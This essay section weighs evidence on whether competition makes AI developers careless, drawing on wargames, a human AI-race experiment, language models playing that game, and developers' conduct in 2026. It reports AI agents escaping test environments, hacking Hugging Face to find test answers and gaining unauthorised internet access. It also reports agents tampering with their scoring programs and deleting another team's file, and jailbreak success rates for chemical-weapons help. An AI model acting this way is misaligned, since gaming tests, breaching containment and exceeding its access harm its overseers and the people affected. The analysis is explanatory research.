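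Researchers should also preregister the test by publishing the rules, the prediction and how they will measure the result before anyone plays. Otherwise they may adjust the game in response to what they see. An article in War on the Rocks describes a wargame in which AI models played two nuclear powers. The designers were surprised that the first run didn't end in war. They gave one side new nuclear weapons, and when the second run also stayed peaceful, they gave that side an explicit objective. This is a sensible way to look for causes of escalation, but it can't show how common escalation is, because the designers chose each change after seeing the previous result.

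Blind coding would replace the facilitators' memories with a record. People who didn't know the prediction, or which version of the game a group had played, would read transcripts and note whether each team had cut its safety work. Several referees could also judge the same move separately, and their level of disagreement would show how much an outcome depended on the referee.

The hardest part of running these wargames is getting real decision-makers to play. Only a handful of people run frontier AI companies, far too few for 78 games, and they might play more responsibly than they really act if they knew researchers were watching. Records of what companies have done under competitive pressure are better evidence about them than a game. Games are more useful for studying governments, which have not yet had to decide whether to stop a rival from building superintelligence.

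## What do laboratory experiments on AI races show?

A laboratory experiment reduces a race to a few choices with fixed payoffs. It needs no referee, and researchers can run it with hundreds of people and count their choices. The experiment closest to the race argument is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han released in July 2026. It puts real people into a race similar to the one in *To regulate or not*, which Han also co-wrote.

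### The rules of the race

Fernández Domingos and Han paired participants recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each player ran a company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

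The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. A winner, but not a loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the fraction of the winner's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent risk.

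The prize is worth far more than the points a player earns each round, and a player with even the smallest lead wins all of it. Under these rules, a player in a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe can expect the following points.

| Maximum risk | Always Safe | Unsafe once | Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 109 | 109 |
| **60%** | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| **90%** | 59 | 99 | 12 |

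A single Unsafe choice greatly increases a player's expected earnings even at the highest risk, unless the rival responds to it.

### The predictions that failed

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often players chose Unsafe.

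The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble did not predict their behaviour in the race. The similar rates matter because most race models assume that developers respond to the size of the danger. When players in the paper's evolutionary model reliably imitate whoever earns more, the model predicts mostly Unsafe play at moderate risks and almost none at 90 percent. The model matches the data best when imitation is weak and much of the behaviour is random.

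The version with a 10 percent risk was run after the first results. In a simple comparison, its players chose Unsafe significantly more often than players in the other two versions, at 64 percent of the time. But each version ran on different dates with a different mix of people. South Africans made up 69 percent of the players at 10 percent risk and 23 percent at 60 percent risk. The difference in Unsafe choices was no longer significant in regressions that adjusted for nationality and other traits and accounted for paired players influencing each other.

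### Copying and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that 338 players made from the second round on. They chose these exploratory analyses after seeing the data, so the results are more likely to be due to chance than those of analyses planned in advance.

The strongest pattern is that players copied their rivals. In the fullest regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round as if the rival had chosen Safe (coefficient 0.607; p = 0.002, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect). A player with a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe choice would have a 65 percent chance after an Unsafe one.

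The evidence for copying is weaker in the preregistered type of regression, where the coefficient is 0.282 (p = 0.057). That regression gives each pair its own typical level of Unsafe play, which leaves less variation for copying to explain. But the pairs were strangers, so they may have reached a shared level by copying each other. Many repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments also find that players copy each other. Copying is partly good for safety, because players who copy also respond to restraint with restraint.

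The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has less support. In a regression that includes each player's first-round choice, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, with a coefficient of −0.296 per step (p = 0.048). Without the first-round choice, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer significant (p = 0.113). Both coefficients give the effect only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. In other cases, the effect also depends on the regression's other terms.

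| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| **Both Safe** | −26% |
| **Player Safe, rival Unsafe** | −8% |
| **Player Unsafe, rival Safe** | +19% |
| **Both Unsafe** | +23% |

After choosing Unsafe themselves, players were if anything more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. In simpler regressions that average over all four cases, being ahead is also associated with slightly more Unsafe play, though not significantly. The title therefore presents a pattern found in some situations as a general rule.

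It also makes a causal claim, although nobody assigned the players their positions. Fernández Domingos and Han themselves describe their coefficients as associations. Unsafe choices put players ahead, which could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind. But the rules also give players who are behind a reason other than fear of losing to choose Unsafe. A player who has given up on winning gets more points per round from Unsafe and faces no risk of a setback. At 90 percent risk, someone who stays half a step behind a rival who always chooses Unsafe can collect 16.6 points for certain over nine rounds, while drawing level would bring an average of 6.8.

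### Nobody raced alone

This experiment can't test whether competition makes people less careful, because every pair competed under the same rules. Players might have chosen Unsafe just as often without a rival, since it paid more in every round.

The researchers also built the speed advantage into the game, so they can observe how people respond to a trade-off between speed and safety, but not whether AI developers face one. In the game, a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm the rival and the public too. If players had shared the danger, they might have been more careful. Or they might have reasoned, as the states in Tan's model do, that their rival would expose them to it anyway.

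*Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023), a much larger project, did compare competition with its absence, though it studied moral behaviour in general. Forty-five research teams each designed an online experiment with a competitive version and a control version, and 18,123 people were randomly assigned to them. Competition made behaviour worse by about 0.086 standard deviations on average, which means a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 52 percent of the time.

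Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect also varies widely between experimental designs, with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about 30 percent of designs. The result of one experiment, including one about AI, is therefore a poor guide to the result of another.

One of the 45 teams reported a result that resembles the falling-behind claim. It wrote in The Conversation (2023) that only the losers of a number-guessing contest became more dishonest, by 0.34 standard deviations. That analysis was exploratory too, and the team noted that nobody had yet replicated it.

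### Earlier races in the laboratory

Economists ran laboratory experiments on races long before anyone framed one around AI. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested a well-known model of patent races in which firms invest in stages. Contrary to the model, leaders did not invest more than close followers, and the race did not approach a monopoly as the gap widened. Zizzo concluded that the theory had only limited support. This is a reason for caution about theoretical AI race models too, because people may not behave as a model predicts even when an experimenter gives them the model's incentives.

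In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) tested whether a head start changes behaviour by starting some pairs of players level and giving one player a lead in others. On average, players who were level made the most effort, leaders made less and followers made the least. Kassab and Xie also describe a 2018 experiment by Aghion and colleagues in which stronger competition made level firms invest more and laggards invest less.

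These followers eased off, whereas followers in the AI experiment pushed harder, judging by its title. One likely reason is that effort in a patent race costs money, which a follower wastes if it loses, while moving faster in the AI game brought in money. A real AI developer that has fallen behind faces both incentives, because it has to pay for more chips but saves money by testing less. It might cut its research budget and its safety work at the same time, which neither kind of experiment allows.

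Patent-race experiments also offer some evidence about agreements. In a 2005 experiment by Silipo, summarised by Kassab and Xie, players could choose to research jointly. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate, but they tended to stop cooperating as they approached the finish. This fits Tan's concern that restraint is hardest to maintain near the end of a race, although the players were competing for a prize and faced no risk of disaster.

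### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the AI race game and compared them with the people who had already played it. They first recalculated the human results from the original data and got almost the same coefficients. Because no new people played, this confirms the original calculations but not the finding itself.

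The table shows how often players chose Unsafe at each maximum risk. The human figures leave out the first round.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 84% | 71% | 63% |

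Of two larger models, Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22 percent of the time over the first five rounds, and Claude Opus 5 chose it 33 percent of the time. The Opus 5 figure is an average across risk levels, and the model switched abruptly from almost always choosing Unsafe at the lowest risk to almost never choosing it at the highest.

The models also varied less than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns. All eleven appeared among the human players, but every Opus 5 player followed one of two, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano players followed one of three. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but its choices depended little on its rival's previous move, which was the best predictor of human choices.

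Researchers who use models as stand-ins for people could easily miss such differences. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) points out that a common test of human likeness gives its best score to a model that always chooses the most common human answer. If 56 percent of people choose Unsafe, a model that always chooses Unsafe matches a randomly chosen person 56 percent of the time. Two randomly chosen people match only 51 percent of the time, so the model scores higher on this test than people do on average.

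Better models may not be better substitutes for people in these experiments. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) cites evidence that models with stronger reasoning come closer to the theoretical optimum than to what people do. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues that models are reliable substitutes only where people stay close to rational choice. Theory already predicts what people will do in those situations, so a substitute adds little.

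The models' behaviour would matter in itself if developers relied on AI for strategic advice. Pham and colleagues told some models that the company's executive was cautious and others that the executive was a risk-taker. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An adviser that behaved this way would mostly reinforce its client's attitude. If rival developers used the same model with similar instructions, they might also all race or all hold back, without the variety of judgment found among people.

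This is only a possibility, because the models were choosing moves in a game rather than advising anyone. It is also unclear how well they understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Larger models may do much better. The researchers warn against treating any of these models as replacements for human participants.

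### From online workers to chief executives

Applying the human results to AI developers is itself reasoning by analogy. The players in the AI game were 28 years old on average, and a setback cost them about £2. They made their decisions alone and anonymously, against a stranger, in a session of about 20 minutes. The head of an AI company has advisers, investors and a public reputation, faces the same rivals for years, and could die in an AI catastrophe. A government's decision also involves many people who may disagree. Applying results from university students, the usual volunteers in economics laboratories, relies on much the same analogy.

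In the Cold War arms race, leaders had real advisers and rivals, and they risked their own lives and countries. In those respects, they resemble the people who will decide about superintelligence far more than online workers in experiments do. But there have been few such races, and nobody can rerun one without the rival to see whether its leaders would have been more careful.

Experimenters can randomly assign some people to race and others to work alone, which makes it likely that any large difference between the groups comes from the competition. A good experiment is therefore better than a past arms race for finding out whether competition can make people careless, but worse for estimating how much safety a company or state would give up. That amount depends on stakes and institutions that are missing from the laboratory.

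The AI race experiment did not vary the competition or the players' starting positions, so its results on copying and falling behind are observational, like evidence from history, but they come from people playing for £2. A stronger version would have some participants develop alone, give others a random head start, and make one player's disaster wipe out both players' earnings. Researchers could also recruit staff from AI companies, who would be more like real developers, though the stakes would still be small.

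## What do AI developers' own actions show?

AI developers' conduct is better evidence about them than the choices of volunteers playing a game for £2, and there is a lot of it from 2026. This evidence doesn't depend on historical precedents, because these companies are in the race that the argument describes. But the race argument is about why developers act as they do, and a record of their actions doesn't directly show that.

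### From June to November 2026

In June, Anthropic called for a way for developers to slow down or pause together and verify that the others had done so. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* attributes the proposal to a fear that AI might start improving itself faster than society can manage.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for answers to the test. Employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* the same month. It has since grown from 1,171 signers to 1,386, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The signers asked only for the tools to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't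 want a pause", only the option of one.

On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Its reasons included the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Anthropic did not pause, arguing that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require it to, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

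OpenAI released Astra on September 3. A few days later, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab could responsibly continue at maximum speed for much longer (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). On September 12, Amodei published his call to pace frontier AI development. He proposed outside evaluators inside the laboratories, then common standards among democracies, then a global agreement, and he committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within 24 hours (Martin, *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*).

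On September 20, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, until October 1, according to *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's own account. During the pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

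The White House Accord followed on September 29. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company will set up internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and create a board committee to read the auditors' reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI, and the companies were already doing, or had promised to do, some of what it covers.

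The releases then continued. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, dates OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to November 17 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon to November 18. By Artificial Analysis's count, Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks.

### Five explanations

According to the race argument, developers have acted this way because they would like to slow down together but don't dare to do so alone. There are four other possible explanations. Developers may be sincerely cautious and willing to give something up for safety. They may want rules that protect them from newcomers. They may want to be known as responsible companies. Or they may stop only when a technical problem leaves them no sensible way to go on. Several of these could be true at once, but they would lead to somewhat different conduct.

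| | Calls for restraint | OpenAI's pauses | White House Accord | Autumn releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Race argument** | calls for joint limits | no long pause alone | a pact that leaves speed free | a fast pace |
| **Sincere caution** | calls for joint limits | pauses even at a high cost | support, and pressure for more | a slower pace, or more testing |
| **Protecting incumbents** | calls for rules that burden newcomers | no pause | support for costly audits | a fast pace |
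| **Publicity** | calls, above all after bad news | short pauses, widely announced | support, because it is cheap | a fast pace |
| **Technical need** | no calls | pauses until the repair is done | indifference | a fast pace after the repair |

Almost all of the explanations predict both the calls for restraint and the accord, so neither helps much in choosing between them. The accord fits Gan's prediction that audits would leave the incentive for speed intact, but a pact written for publicity would look the same. The accord's audits could still do some good, given that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored seven of twelve companies at zero for involving internal auditors.

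The pace of releases after September's speeches need not be hypocritical, though it looks that way. Someone who sincerely wants everyone to slow down, but expects to lose by slowing down alone, will sign the statement and still release the model. It is also unclear whether the pace was fast. OpenAI took 75 days to get from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, and nobody outside the company knows how long it would have taken without the pauses.

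Martin thinks the companies see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. This fits a stag hunt better, because in a prisoner's dilemma each company would still race even with that assurance. If the companies really lack assurance, Anthropic's offer to admit evaluators makes sense, because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can keep to a safe pace when each sees soon enough what the other is doing.

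### How much did the pauses cost?

OpenAI slowed down alone twice in about three months. The pauses are the most informative part of the record because they are actions rather than statements. They refute the strongest version of the race argument, in which competition prevents any developer from slowing down alone.

Yet the pauses were a small sacrifice. If a pause stopped all of a developer's progress while a rival on the same path continued, then with METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the rival's model would have a time horizon 7 percent longer after 11 days and 17 percent longer after the 25 days of both pauses together. These figures leave out some lost progress, because OpenAI's largest run stayed on hold beyond the two weeks and the company decided not to restart the run in which the model had escaped. But they also assume that all progress stopped, when other research went on.

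OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing as the work it monitored, close to what Anthropic's first classifiers added. But the September pause didn't interrupt sales. ChatGPT and the service that OpenAI sells to programmers ran as usual, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

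Technical need explains the pauses at least as well as caution does. Each pause followed a containment failure, and after the second, OpenAI resumed work once it had made repairs. A monopolist whose AI had just attacked another company would probably have stopped too. OpenAI was also short of chips. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company was weighing a joint slowdown and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it lacked capacity. A company short of chips loses less by pausing training, since the pause could free chips for paying customers.

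Whether publicity played a part in the second pause depends on when the pause began. OpenAI says it began on September 20, five days before the public heard about it. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places the decision on September 25, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed embarrassing incidents on federal websites. If Condon is right, the pause lasted six days and came when the company most needed good news. OpenAI's internal logs would settle which date is correct.

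### Who gains from a slowdown?

Critics have suggested several selfish reasons for the companies to want a slowdown. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, an article that first appeared in The Conversation, suggests that a voluntary slowdown could delay stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders' proposed ban on superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese rivals from catching up. The companies could also use the time to earn back what they have spent, or to hide a plateau in their progress.

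The last suggestion doesn't fit the evidence. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving faster than before, and even its lowest estimate of the new pace is above the old one. The other suggestions are plausible, but all are compatible with sincerity. A company could support export controls whether it fears AI or DeepSeek. The article's claim that commercial rivals rarely hold back rests partly on a precedent, Boeing's 737 MAX.

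Money is the more obvious motive for going fast. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, and that only better and better models could justify those valuations. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would delay its listing until it could make confident safety decisions. The delay may have cost OpenAI less than it appears, because the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, as Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

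The Chinese government suspected that the September calls were motivated by state interests. A TechRadar article titled *Pacing the Frontier* reports that Beijing dismissed them as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had given it some grounds for suspicion, since his essay describes a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger and his plan would restrict chips for countries that don't accept safety rules. Those restrictions could enforce an agreement or keep China behind, and China's leaders can't tell from the essay which purpose would prevail.

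American officials gave two different reasons for not slowing down. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that the United States can't pause because the Chinese won't. That reason would disappear if China paused, so it is compatible with a stag hunt. Trump gave a reason that would still apply. He said that there is no second place in AI, and he said of cooperation with China, "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" A leader who thinks this way prefers racing to a mutual pause, at least while his country is ahead. The two governments did agree in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

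Both men are politicians, and either may have been bargaining. Still, their statements are direct evidence of how the US government ranks the outcomes, and they come from officials who took part in the decision rather than from an analogy with the 1950s.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need, has allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

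GovAI's policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also considered their rivals' models when they judged how much risk their own would add. Any of them might therefore lower its safeguards if a competitor released a similar model with weaker ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that standards could weaken collectively over time. OpenAI's clause may change, since the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

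If the race argument is right, we should expect clauses of this kind, but OpenAI's version limits how far standards can fall. Suppose that OpenAI and a rival with the same clause both have safeguards rated 10 on some scale. Neither has a reason to lower its safeguards first, and neither may go below the other. If a third developer with no such clause releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 4, both can drop to just above 4 but no further, so the least careful developer determines how low the others can go. The clause is a promise to be careful as long as everyone else is, which is how a player behaves in a stag hunt.

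A sincerely cautious company might write the same clause. If terrorists can already get help from a rival's model, refusing them prevents little harm, because one model can substitute for another. This reasoning about misuse doesn't apply to a model that might escape its developer's control, because a second escape would add to the danger of the first. A company that relaxed its containment because a rival had done so could not defend the decision on safety grounds, and competition would be the most likely explanation.

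### One market, very different models

In December 2026, Gray Swan, a security start-up, published test results showing how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a large file another team was using. The table gives some of the rates, most of them from the Ukrainian report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026).

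| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| **Gemini 4 Neon** | Google | 8.0% |
| **Grok 4.7** | xAI | 50.9% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan used 25 scenarios and ran each variant five times. If each scenario had one variant, that would be 125 runs per model, and a rate of 0.8 percent would be a single run. The order of the top few models may therefore be partly due to chance, but the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is too large for that.

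Cheating rates differ almost 80-fold among companies that sell to the same customers in the same month. This contradicts, at least for cheating, the occasional claim that competition forces all developers down to a common low standard. The race argument can hold without that claim, since weaker teams in the 2013 model can take more risk than stronger ones. The results loosely fit that pattern. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the strongest developers, have the seven lowest rates, while open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot have some of the highest.

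The two Google models are a reason not to infer much from the pattern. Their rates differ by 55 percentage points, which competition between companies can't easily explain, since both models have the same owner and face the same rivals. The likelier causes are that Flash is Google's line of cheaper models and that version 3.8 belongs to an older generation. If differences in size and age can matter this much within one company, they could also explain much of the difference between companies.

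Low cheating rates are also weak evidence of sacrifice, since customers don't want agents that delete their colleagues' files. Harm to the public is a better test, and Gray Swan also measures some of it by trying to trick models into helping with chemical weapons. A single attempt succeeds 1.4 percent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent of the time with Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have a 25 percent chance of succeeding at least once with Astra and a 69 percent chance with Neon. Both companies have clearly worked to reduce a danger that falls mostly on outsiders, but we don't know how much more they would have done without rivals.

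### Why motives are hard to infer

We can't measure how competition affects OpenAI, because there is no OpenAI without competitors to compare it with. Comparing it with Anthropic or Google doesn't help, because they are in the race too. Even clear evidence of carelessness doesn't show that competition caused it. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The executives may have been afraid of losing to Anthropic, or they may not have believed the warnings.

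thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, makes a suggestion that would change the diagnosis. He thinks that the labs are massively underinvesting in safety even by the standard of their own selfish interests. If he is right, part of the neglect is a mistake, and the companies could correct it without waiting for anyone else.

The companies also know that journalists, legislators and investors are watching, and they give up little by making most of their statements. A year of statements can therefore teach us less about a developer's sincerity than one decision that requires a significant sacrifice. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose we are 50 percent confident that a developer is sincere. If a sincere developer would call for a slowdown 90 percent of the time and an insincere one 60 percent of the time, hearing the call should raise our confidence only to 60 percent. If a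 sincere developer would abandon an expensive training run half the time and an insincere one a tenth of the time, seeing the developer abandon one should raise our confidence from 50 to 83 percent.

Evidence of unannounced restraint, or of how long pauses last, would help distinguish the explanations better than anything on record so far. If a court case or a leak revealed that a company had quietly delayed a model for months, publicity could not be the reason. If a company pauses out of technical need, the pause should end when the repair is finished, whereas under the race argument it should end sooner if a rival has just released something better.

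Lobbying records would help identify companies that want protection from newcomers. Curi and colleagues quote Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who says that technology companies have long paid lobbyists to oppose what they support in public. The kind of rule a company lobbies for is also evidence of its motives. An audit that costs every developer $50 million takes 5 percent of revenue from a company that earns $1 billion but 0.1 percent from one that earns $50 billion. A cap on computing power, by contrast, restricts the largest developers first. An incumbent that wanted protection would favour the audit and fight the cap, while one that feared its own models should accept both.

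OpenAI's 11-day pause in September was also a small test of how its rivals would respond. They should have hurried to use the time if the race argument is right about them, or slowed down if they were waiting for someone else to go first. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and suspended non-essential training, but Anthropic had had escapes of its own by then and may have been responding to those. A longer pause by one leading company, while the others had no such troubles, would be much stronger evidence, especially if evaluators inside the other companies recorded how those companies used the time.
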